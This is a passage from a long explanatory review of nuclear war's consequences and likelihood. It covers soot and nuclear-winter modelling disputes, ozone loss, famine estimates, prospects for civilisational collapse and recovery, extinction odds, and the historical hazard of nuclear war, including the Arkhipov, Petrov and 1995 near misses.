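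A suburb is a poor stand-in for central Karachi, but Toon's group may have overstated how well Karachi would burn by assuming 11 tonnes of fuel per person, a figure derived from the developed world. The 6 per cent figure is harder to trust, because a short simulation leaves out the later hours of the fire and the following days, when sunlight would lift the smoke further. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that condensing water plays a large part in lifting a firestorm's soot into the stratosphere, which supports the objection about moisture.

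Benjamin Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, simulated the same war between India and Pakistan with different fuel loads. At 10 kg per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not respond. At 160 kg, about the fuel load of Hamburg in 1943, and with everything burning, enough soot reached the stratosphere to cool the planet, though the effect faded after roughly four years, sooner than in most earlier simulations. This study is the most helpful for locating the disagreement because one model produced both sides' results, depending on the fuel load. Most measured averages for cities lie between those two values, where the outcome is least certain.

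Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s university scientists have mostly warned of severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a policy that treats nuclear weapons as usable, and that their scientists don't cooperate with civilian colleagues. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* adds that Los Alamos has not made its data and code easily available, so outside researchers can't reproduce its work.

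The university research has weaknesses too. A small number of researchers did most of it, and many later studies reuse the same few simulations, so the number of papers can overstate the amount of independent evidence. Motives are a poor guide to who is right about fuel loads, since Wagman's team worked at a weapons laboratory and still found that dense fires could cool the world.

### What the National Academies committee concluded

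Congress ordered an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee set out four scenarios for future modelling: a large war with 2,000 warheads, a moderate one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. It also suggested that states would use about half of their stockpiles and keep the rest to deter other enemies. That assumption, which comes from studies in 1975 and 1985, seems reasonable for a government that expects to survive the war, but less so for one that believes it is about to lose its weapons.

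The National Academies review is useful because it checks each step from burning cities to food supply. The committee found that current research and models leave great uncertainty about how cities burn, how much soot rain would remove, and how crops and trade would respond. It warned that these uncertainties build up from one step to the next. The committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate what its four scenarios would do to the climate or to people. Its task also excluded radioactive fallout. The review therefore provides no new estimate of soot, cooling or deaths, and neither side of the nuclear winter debate can fairly claim that it settles the question.

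The committee's main recommendation was that several research teams run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would help most if it included the fires, because comparing climate models that all start with 150 Tg of soot would not resolve the biggest disagreement. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Ross expects its report in 2027 and notes that the UN last studied the environmental effects in 1988.

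### Sunlight, cooling and ozone

A rough calculation shows how soot would darken the sky. Spread evenly over the Earth, 5 Tg comes to about 0.01 grams per square metre. A gram of fine soot absorbs about as much light as a black sheet of 7.5 m². If *m* is the soot above each square metre, in grams, the fraction of sunlight that gets through is roughly

$$T = e^{-7.5m}$$

By this formula, 5 Tg of soot blocks about 7 per cent of sunlight and 150 Tg about 89 per cent. Doubling the soot to 300 Tg would raise the loss only to 99 per cent, since little light would be left to block. Small amounts of soot matter so much because the first few teragrams block the most light per tonne. These figures are somewhat high, because soot particles clump together as they age and then block less light.

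Land cools within weeks and oceans over years. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* puts the coldest period two to three years after the war. Less sunlight also reduces evaporation, and therefore rain. Simulations with 5 Tg of soot show the world cooling by an average of about 1.8 °C and getting 8 per cent less rain for at least five years. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree, which confirms that a haze in the stratosphere lowers temperatures. It is only a partial check on the simulations, because the volcanic particles mostly reflected light instead of absorbing it, so they did not heat the air and rise higher as soot would.

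Hot soot would also damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that burns skin. In some simulations it warms parts of the stratosphere by as much as 80 °C. Warmth speeds up the reaction in which an oxygen atom and an ozone molecule turn into ordinary oxygen:

$$\mathrm{O} + \mathrm{O_3} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{O_2}$$

Nitrogen oxides from the fireballs and fires destroy more ozone. In 2021 Bardeen and colleagues estimated that the world would lose about 25 per cent of its ozone after a 5 Tg war and, at the peak, about 75 per cent after a 150 Tg war. In 2025 Simchan Yook and colleagues included chlorine and bromine from burning city materials and used newer chemistry, which raised the estimated loss for a 5 Tg war to about 40 per cent.

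*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses both sets of simulations to estimate deaths from skin cancer. For 5 Tg, it projects about 5,300 extra deaths within 15 years using Bardeen's simulation, or 9,800 within 10 years using Yook's. Over a century, the totals reach about 21,000 and 75,000. The larger total is close to the number of people who died of skin cancer in 2000 alone.

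Xu and colleagues estimate that 150 Tg of soot would lead to about 8,500 fewer skin cancer deaths in the first 15 years. The smoke would block about 90 per cent of the most harmful ultraviolet light within six months. Ultraviolet levels would climb to about 40 per cent above normal in the eighth and ninth years, when the smoke has thinned but the ozone has not recovered. The early protection outweighs this later damage. Xu and colleagues assume that the population stays as it was in 2000, nobody dies in the war or the famine, and people spend as much time outdoors as before. Skin cancer would not threaten civilisation in any case, but ultraviolet light might do more harm through crops and wildlife. The one crop study that *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* mentions found that ultraviolet light matters only in the most severe wars.

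### Harvests and deaths

Cold slows plant growth and shortens the season between the last spring frost and the first autumn frost, and a single frosty night at the wrong time can kill a field of rice. Farms far from the equator suffer first, including those in much of the grain belt of North America, Russia, Ukraine and northern China.

In 2020, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues used six crop models to simulate harvests after a nuclear war that put 5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. Over five years, world output fell by about 13 per cent for maize, 11 per cent for wheat, 3 per cent for rice and 17 per cent for soybeans. The loss in the worst year was about four times the largest on record. Food stocks and trade could make up for most of the shortfall in the first year, but after four years, maize and wheat supplies were down by more than a fifth in 71 countries with a combined population of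 1.3 billion. Because the results come from six models, they are some of the firmest evidence on harvests, provided that 5 Tg of soot would reach the stratosphere.

The best-known estimate of famine deaths comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. For six amounts of soot, they simulated the weather over farmland and the oceans and calculated how much food each country could get from its crops, livestock and fisheries. Average cooling over farmland peaked at 1.5 °C with 5 million tonnes of soot and nearly 15 °C with 150 million tonnes. They assumed that the food would be divided so that as many people as possible received just enough to survive, about 1,900 kilocalories a day, and counted everyone else as dead by the end of the second year.

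| Soot | War | Famine deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 explosions of 15 kt | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 2010 population that Xia's team used, about 6.7 billion. The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China. Famine alone would pass Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for civilisational devastation at around 17 or 18 Tg of soot. A war of 4,400 explosions would produce about 20 Tg, just above that level, using the middle values in the earlier soot table, but less than the mildest case in this table using the low values.

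These death tolls depend on assumptions about trade and farming as well as the weather. Xia's team assumed that all international trade in food would stop, which would devastate countries that import most of their grain and leave exporters such as Australia with food that hungry people elsewhere could not get. For the figures in the table, the team also assumed that people would eat half of the crops now grown as animal feed and livestock would eat the rest. Switching more feed to people would save lives, since animals use up most of the energy in what they eat. The study also included little adaptation by farmers, such as changing crops or moving them towards the equator.

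Morgan Rivers and colleagues made the opposite assumptions in 2024. In their model, many or even all of the famine deaths could be prevented if trade continued and countries adapted quickly and on a large scale, partly by producing emergency foods. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* presents this as a sign that physical limits need not cause mass starvation. Its author and several of Rivers's co-authors work with an organisation that develops such foods, so they have reason to hope the approach would work. Rivers's result is best read as what a well-organised world could achieve, and Xia's as what might happen if governments looked after only their own people and farmers changed little.

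Neither result is a firm limit. Xia's team did not count the loss of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Another study estimates that shortages of such supplies could cut harvests by up to 70 per cent in some places, and part of that loss would add to the damage from the cold. Deaths could therefore exceed the figures in the table even if the climate model is right. Crop models also have a basic weakness because researchers have not calibrated them for light as dim as a nuclear winter would bring, and trials in growth chambers began only recently.

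The timing would make cooperation harder. The world stores roughly nine months of food, but the second and third years would be the coldest, so governments would have to decide whether to share food while their own reserves ran out. Governments have cooperated poorly under much less pressure. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice sales to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months, although the global harvest had not failed.

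## Whether industrial civilisation would collapse and could recover

A large nuclear war might stop industry everywhere. The survivors might die out, or their descendants might never rebuild an industrial society. These are separate claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Industry would collapse worldwide only if no country or region kept enough power, fuel and manufacturing to run on its own. Humanity would go extinct only if every group of survivors died out. Industry would be lost permanently only if survivors never rebuilt it, however many centuries they had.

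### Places that might keep their farms and factories

Australia comes up most often in research on where people could best withstand a global catastrophe. It grows much more food than it eats, has coal, gas and iron ore, and lies in the Southern Hemisphere, where wide oceans would moderate the cold if sunlight were blocked. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on disasters that block sunlight, wreck infrastructure or spread disease. Australia was the only country those documents named as resilient to all three. The reviewers counted mentions and added their own inferences, so the result reflects researchers' opinions rather than a test of resilience. They also warn that Australia's alliance with the United States might make it a target.

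The Independent reported that a team from the University of Otago and Adapt Research compared 38 island nations and picked out Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. Matt Boyd worked on both this study and the review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

New Zealand could probably feed itself but might not keep its industry. A severe nuclear winter might cool it by up to 5 °C, and its crop yields fall by 8 to 61 per cent in simulations of various nuclear winters, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*. The country normally exports most of the food it produces, so even the largest of these losses might leave enough for its five million people. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports its petrol and diesel, which it needs for tractors and milk tankers. It makes some of its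 own nitrogen fertiliser, but it has few factories that could make a replacement turbine or transformer. People in Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands, who grow plenty of food with little machinery, could survive in a world without industry but couldn't keep industry going themselves.

Brazil and Argentina have large food surpluses and much more manufacturing. Jehn and colleagues rate both highly but note their inequality and past political instability. Brazil also gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, and in the 150 Tg scenario rainfall over the world's cropland falls by about two-thirds.

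Industrial output can fall much further than the damage would suggest. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where the loss of about 30 per cent of industrial capacity led to a drop of about 80 per cent in production. The bombing explains only part of that drop, because a blockade was also depriving Japanese factories of raw materials. But a factory in São Paulo would face similar shortages after a nuclear war.

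None of these studies modelled whether a region could run mines, power stations and machine shops for ten years on its own supplies. A region wouldn't have to preserve all of today's technology to remain industrial. An Australia that ran out of microchips but kept coal power, steelworks and railways would still be an industrial society, roughly like those of the 1930s. Going back to older methods would be hard, because modern plants depend on digital controls. Ukraine's grid was old enough that engineers could run it by hand after Russian cyberattacks, but many newer grids can't be run that way.

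The researcher Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, asked experts about a disaster that would kill half of humanity but leave buildings and the climate intact. Most thought it exceedingly unlikely that power, water, transport and government would fail everywhere. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, was among the minority who thought it would probably cause a collapse. A large nuclear war would also destroy infrastructure and might cool the planet, so the majority's confidence doesn't apply to it.

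### Emergency foods

Factories would stop in any case if their workers starved. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues calculated month by month how far trade and emergency foods could reduce the famine after a nuclear war that put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere (*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, 2024). Most of the team works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which develops such foods.

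The table gives figures from the manuscript that Rivers and colleagues submitted to the journal. Each figure is the share of people who could get 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. Each row adds a measure to those in the rows above.

| Measure | No food trade between countries | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Wasting less, and moving some feed and biofuel crops to people | 29% | 52% |
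| Saving stored food for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| Feeding people before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

Trade alone adds 18 percentage points to the starting 51 per cent, and emergency foods alone add 17. Together they add 58, because countries with natural gas, paper mills or warm fields can then feed countries that have none of these. The world would therefore need both to feed everyone.

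The emergency foods are cold-tolerant crops, seaweed, greenhouse crops, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. The greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, more than India's cropland. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that bacterial protein, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per kilogram, could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years. By then the coldest period would be under way or over. Nutrition is less of an obstacle. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that a mix of such foods could prevent life-threatening deficiencies, provided governments had prepared.

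The model leaves out bombed infrastructure, continued fighting, bank failures and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seed. Building the factories for these foods would require a working industrial economy, so the model cannot show that industry would survive.

It is doubtful whether trade would continue. About two-thirds of countries are net food importers, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, and Jehn (2024) found that the world's food trade withstands small shocks but not large ones. Farmers who already use little fuel or fertiliser would lose least if industry failed. Other farmers would have to replace tractors with hand tools and animals. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* assumes that people could make and distribute enough of these tools, and warns that harvests would fall further if they couldn't.

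### Whether the survivors could die out

Extinction would require far more deaths than any study of nuclear war predicts. In the worst famine estimate, by Xia's team, 80 per cent of people die, which would leave about 1.7 billion of today's population alive. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group would not necessarily die out, though inherited diseases would be more common. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

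Rodriguez asks whether each of three disasters would cause human extinction within about a generation. If half of humanity died but buildings and the climate were unharmed, she thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely. She thinks it would be very unlikely after a nuclear war and nuclear winter that killed 90 per cent of people, and fairly unlikely if nuclear and biological weapons together killed 99.99 per cent, leaving 800,000 survivors. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

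After the nuclear winter in her second case, she expects many of the 800 million survivors to starve or to kill each other over food. She guesses that the population would fall to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. Leftover supplies would last the remaining people between a year and a decade, and in that time they could learn to fish and farm where the climate is mildest.

Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people depend on subsistence farming and already know how to grow their own food. Many other people might not know how to live without shops and running water. European explorers often died for lack of such knowledge in places where local people lived well, as when most of the Burke and Wills party starved in the Australian interior in 1861. But survivors of a collapse would have knives, lighters, fishing rods and printed survival guides. Rodriguez checked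 one popular guide and found nearly everything the explorers had needed to know.

She supports her conclusion with a simple calculation. If the survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each group independently has a probability *p* of dying out, the probability of extinction is

$$P = p^n$$

Eight million survivors might form 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is only about 1 in 3,000. If the survivors instead formed 80 groups of 100,000, each with the same 99 per cent chance, the chance of losing them all would be 45 per cent. Rodriguez finds this second case implausible, because virtually everyone in a group the size of a small city would have to die.

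The weak point is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent, and she says so herself. Suppose there is also a probability *q* that something kills every group at once. Then

$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^n$$

and no number of groups can bring the risk below *q*. If *q* is just 1 per cent, the 1-in-3,000 risk becomes about thirty times as large. What matters, then, is whether anything could reach every group.

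Fallout probably could not kill every survivor of a nuclear war. A 1983 study estimated that a war of 10,000 megatons would leave lethal fallout over about 30 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Rodriguez scales this down to 7.5 per cent for the roughly 2,500 megatons in the American and Russian arsenals. Abandoned nuclear reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one. Cold would reach everyone, but models of a Russian-American war show temperatures falling by 10 to 30 °C in the north and by 5 to 10 °C in the south, where some farming could continue. An engineered disease is harder to rule out, although it would spread slowly between groups that rarely met. The risk would be much greater if the only survivors were crowded into one small region, where a single drought or attack could kill them all.

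80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone. Yet for the nuclear winter case, she reports spending only two to three hours on radiation and one to two on conflict. She describes the work as a first step, and her numbers are informed guesses. But even if only one in a thousand of those 1.7 billion people lived through the following years, more than a million would remain.

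Rodriguez deliberately leaves out slower routes to extinction. One is a second war, perhaps fought with worse weapons by states that had rebuilt under the same rivalries. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), treats great-power war as dangerous largely because it raises other risks in this way. Another is a long period without industry that ends when an asteroid or a supervolcano strikes people who can't defend themselves. That risk looks small, since Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 per cent over ten thousand years. The second-war route is much harder to estimate and doesn't depend on how many people the first war killed.

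### Starting industry again

Ord and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, both think survivors would probably rebuild. MacAskill makes his case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The survivors would start with advantages nobody had in 1700. They would have crops and animals that earlier farmers took thousands of years to breed, tens of billions of tonnes of steel in buildings and vehicles, and millions of books. Knowing that engines, vaccines and electric light are possible would also help them work out what to look for.

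The crops, materials and records that survivors would inherit all have limits. Many modern crops are hybrids whose seeds yield less in the next generation, so survivors would want older varieties. Steel rusts, and digital records would be unreadable without electricity. Books also leave out much of what skilled workers know. When the United States wanted to make more of a classified warhead material called Fogbank in the 2000s, it no longer had the factory or most of the staff who understood the process. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even with the original records and an intact industrial economy.

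There is stronger historical evidence that farming would return after a collapse than that industry would. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and other countries copied it, so nobody knows how much it depended on luck. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) concludes that survivors could industrialise again, but perhaps much more slowly than the first time.

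The main argument against recovery is that a second industrial revolution might be impossible if people have already burned the easily reached fossil fuels and nothing else supplies enough heat. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and later economies added oil that lay close to the surface. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument and states that the easily accessible fuels have been used up.

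That is an exaggeration for coal. Britain mined between two and three billion tonnes from 1700 to 1850, an amount the world now mines every three or four months. Proved reserves, the coal that companies could profitably extract today, are a little over a trillion tonnes. Much of that lies deep underground, but a large amount is shallow. The US Energy Information Administration counts about 425 billion tonnes in known American deposits, nearly a third of it within reach of surface mines. Australia's Latrobe Valley has an estimated 65 billion tonnes of brown coal, often under only 10 to 20 metres of earth.

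Brown coal is up to two-thirds water, so it burns poorly and is unsuitable for an ordinary blast furnace, but it can still heat a boiler. Ord adds that abandoned mines would give survivors easier access to coal than eighteenth-century miners had. Many of those mines would flood, but the first practical steam engines were built to pump water out of mines and ran on the coal mined there.

Oil would be harder to get. Proved reserves are about 1.7 trillion barrels, but most of it lies under the sea, in tar sands, or a kilometre or more down. Edwin Drake's 1859 well, which started the American oil industry, struck oil at 21 metres. Survivors could manage without oil at first, as Britain did when it industrialised, but they would find it difficult to restore modern farming and transport.

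Coal depletion is therefore a weak reason to expect permanent collapse after a war in the near future. It would be a stronger reason if the world kept mining nine billion tonnes of coal a year for another century, which is partly why MacAskill argues for leaving easily accessible coal in the ground.

In a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, Dartnell described how industrial civilisation could restart with little or no fossil fuel. MacAskill (2022) called it the only other detailed treatment of recovery that he knew of. In Dartnell's account, electricity is easier to supply than heat. Wind and water can turn generators built from salvaged copper, but smelting iron and making glass, bricks and cement all take a great deal of heat. Charcoal burns hot enough, and Brazilian companies still make millions of tonnes of iron with it, but growing the wood for it takes land.

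A hectare of managed woodland might grow five tonnes of dry wood a year, which gives about as much heat as 2.5 tonnes of coal. Britain burned roughly 60 million tonnes of coal in 1850. Replacing that coal with wood would have taken 24 million hectares of woodland, more than all the land in Great Britain. Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best, and that it would most likely happen somewhere with fast rivers and large forests, such as Scandinavia or Canada. A small population would have more forest per person but fewer people to specialise as engineers and toolmakers.

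### Evidence from past collapses

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans from 1347 to 1351, and England's population did not recover until the seventeenth century. Courts, farms, universities and the Church carried on, so the death of half the population does not by itself destroy a civilisation. But the plague left fields, buildings and tools intact, and most people ate food from nearby farms. A nuclear war would destroy buildings and tools and cut off supplies, all of which industrial economies need, so the Black Death is a poor guide to whether industry would keep running.

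Other cases are closer in some respects. After 1492, disease, war and forced labour killed up to 90 per cent of the people of the Americas over about 150 years. The peoples survived, but conquerors replaced their states. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to perhaps 50,000. Western Europeans took centuries to build on the same scale again, while Constantinople and China kept large cities and old skills that later spread. MacAskill points to Hiroshima, where some trams ran again within three days and the population recovered in about a decade. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and after a large war there might be no outside help.

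Past cold spells are the closest precedents for nuclear winter. Volcanic eruptions cooled European summers by around 2 °C after the year 536. Societies where more people took part in politics tended to cope better with such periods, according to research that Jehn and colleagues reviewed. They credit imports from Russia with averting famine in Europe after the Tambora eruption of 1815, which cooled the world by about half a degree. These events are comparable at most to the smallest nuclear war in the famine studies, which cools the world by about 1.8 °C, and no recorded society has lived through anything like the 150 Tg scenario.

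### A recovered society with worse values

A discussion of *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, separates the chance that civilisation recovers from the chance that it flourishes afterwards. Suppose survivors had a 95 per cent chance of rebuilding, and the rebuilt world had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. The risk of tyranny would then be 19 per cent, nearly four times the risk of never rebuilding. These numbers are invented. Today's world might also end in tyranny without a war, so only the increase in that risk would count as a harm of the war.

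MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable and depended on particular campaigners and political events. If so, a society that industrialised a second time might keep slavery or something like it. Jehn and colleagues also note that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises.

The change could be for better or worse, however. In western Europe the shortage of workers after the Black Death helped peasants escape serfdom, while in much of eastern Europe landlords later tightened their control. Since one plague could lead to such different results, nobody can confidently predict politics centuries after a nuclear war.

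### How much harm each size of war would do

A war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons would probably fall short of civilisational devastation. Even Xia's estimate puts famine deaths at about 4 per cent of the world's population. Higher prices and lost trade would hurt industry outside South Asia, but there is little reason to expect it to stop.

The same two countries could cause civilisational devastation if they used 250 to 500 weapons, many of them larger. The outcome would depend on how much soot the war produced, which is disputed, and on whether exporters kept selling grain. Even after such devastation, the main industrial countries would still have their factories, power stations and refineries.

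An all-out war involving the United States, Russia, their allies and China could reach that grade even without a nuclear winter, if the loss of output lasted more than a decade. Worldwide industrial collapse becomes a real possibility if severe cooling and a breakdown of trade follow, though nobody has shown that Australia or South America would lose their industry too. The evidence does not support predicting extinction from any war with present arsenals. An existential catastrophe would require a further development, such as a failure to industrialise again, a worse war later or a permanent tyranny. There are arguments about these outcomes but hardly any measurements.

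## How likely a nuclear war is

A war that is unlikely in any one year can still be likely over a lifetime. Forecasters therefore often work with the annual hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the annual hazard of nuclear war is *p*, the chance of getting through one year without such a war is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one nuclear war in *n* years is

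$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

An annual risk of nuclear war of 0.1 per cent amounts to a risk of about 10 per cent over a century. An annual risk of 0.5 per cent amounts to about 39 per cent, and 1 per cent to about 63 per cent. Nobody living through a typical decade could tell these annual risks apart, but over a century they determine whether a nuclear war is more likely than not.

The real hazard changes from year to year, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1992. Scouras notes that even a very low hazard makes a war nearly certain over enough years, unless the hazard falls. If it started at 1 per cent a year and fell by a fiftieth of its value each year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 39 per cent.

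### What 81 years without a nuclear war show

The simplest way to estimate the hazard is to use the historical record. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it happens in the next trial at

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent a year. The rule assumes that, before looking at any evidence, every annual probability from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, which few people would believe about nuclear war. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6 per cent from the same record, so the estimate depends heavily on which assumption is chosen.

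The 81 years without a nuclear war rule out a very high annual risk. If the risk had been 3.6 per cent a year, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going that long without one, so a statistician can reject any higher figure with 95 per cent confidence. But the record is compatible with any risk from 3.6 per cent down to almost zero, so a nuclear war within a century could be anything from nearly certain to so unlikely that it would hardly be worth worrying about.

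People also disagree about which past events to count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, most of the forecasters who discussed past frequency started from zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far smaller than the catastrophe they were asked about. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some set those aside because they happened during a world war. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate tenfold or more.

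The record may also make the past look safer than it was. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone alive would look back on a history without one, whether the risk had been small or large. Writers on catastrophic risk call this form of survivorship bias the anthropic shadow.

The size of the bias depends on how many people a war would kill. If many copies of the world had started in 1945, each with a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, about 44 per cent of them would have had no nuclear war by now. If every war killed 80 per cent of the population, as in the worst famine estimate, about 80 per cent of the people alive today would live in copies that had avoided war. Their peaceful history would be weak evidence of safety. If every war killed 4 per cent, the figure would be 45 per cent, and there would be almost no bias. Philosophers disagree about whether to weight evidence by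 the number of observers at all.

The anthropic shadow is the bias that arises because people can only observe histories in which they survived. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, argues that it is not a strong objection to estimates of how likely nuclear war is, because most such wars would probably leave survivors. He still compares humanity to the winner of a coin-flipping contest, who shouldn't conclude much about the coin or their own skill.

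### Three near misses

Wars that nearly happened might provide more evidence. The most famous case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. On 27 October American ships dropped small warning charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost radio contact. By some accounts its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and wanted to fire the torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to agree.

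If those accounts are right, perhaps only one more failure would have led to a nuclear explosion at sea. A nuclear war would also have required President John F. Kennedy to respond with nuclear weapons, and a full-scale war would have required both sides to keep escalating. Kennedy later said that during the crisis he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, looking back 26 years later, put it at no more than 1 in 100. Scouras thinks one could argue for either estimate. Averaged over 81 years, Kennedy's estimate would add about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points to the annual hazard, and Bundy's at most about 0.01.

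On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm. For a war to start, Petrov would have had to report the attack as genuine, his superiors to believe him although ground radar showed nothing, and Soviet leaders to order a launch within minutes. These three further failures would not have been independent. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and the resulting tension could have made everyone in the chain more willing to believe the warning.

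On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the operators. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who did not order a launch. For a war to start, the radar crews would have had to fail to notice that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and Yeltsin would have had to order retaliation against a single missile at a time of fairly good relations with Washington. This alarm went further up the chain of command than Petrov's, but the political danger was much lower. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, cites the incident as evidence that the danger outlasted the Cold War.

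Some people think luck prevented disaster in these incidents, because the outcome depended on who was on duty, while others think the safeguards worked, because each time a person or a second sensor stopped the error. The records of the Cuban missile crisis contain many more such moments, which Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* attributes to incomplete information, subordinates acting wrongly and simple mistakes.

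Counting near misses cannot settle the dispute. If they happen *f* times a year and each has a probability *r* of becoming a war, the annual hazard from this route is *f* × *r*. If historians found ten forgotten near misses in the archives, they would have to raise *f*, but they would also have a reason to lower *r*, because none of the ten led to war. The years without a nuclear war mostly limit *f* × *r*, rather than *f* or *r* separately. Raising or lowering the estimate requires judging how close each incident came to war, and one team in the tournament called such adjustments "very subjective".

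### Whether deterrence keeps the hazard low

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make war between the states that own them very unlikely, and even that the world would be safer if more states had them. In an ordinary war a leader can hope to win with tolerable losses, but even a reckless or poorly informed leader can see that attacking a nuclear power might mean losing several cities. Waltz thought even a modest chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack. Scouras finds the argument consistent with history, since nuclear powers have been very reluctant to fight each other directly. When India and Pakistan did fight, in 1999 and 2025, they stopped well short of using nuclear weapons.

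Many specialists still hold a version of this view. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the experts and skilled forecasters who gave low probabilities argued that the prospect of mutual destruction discourages nuclear use even during a war, that most leaders want to avoid catastrophe, and that better safety mechanisms have made accidents less likely.

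Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence, replied to such arguments on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013). He complained that nuclear scholars ignore apparent failures of deterrence, whereas aviation investigators study every crash. His examples include the Middle East war of 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel although it was widely thought to have nuclear weapons, and the Falklands War of 1982, when Argentina seized islands from nuclear-armed Britain. The attackers in both wars had limited aims and no nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence about whether deterrence prevents nuclear attacks, but they do show that leaders sometimes gamble that a nuclear power will not use its weapons.

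Other things may also have kept the peace between the great powers, such as memories of the Second World War, trade and stable alliances. The record is too short to show that deterrence is as reliable as its defenders hope. To keep the risk of nuclear war below 1 per cent per century, the annual risk would have to be no more than about 0.01 per cent. At that level, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been 99 per cent, compared with 67 per cent at an annual risk of 0.5 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.5.

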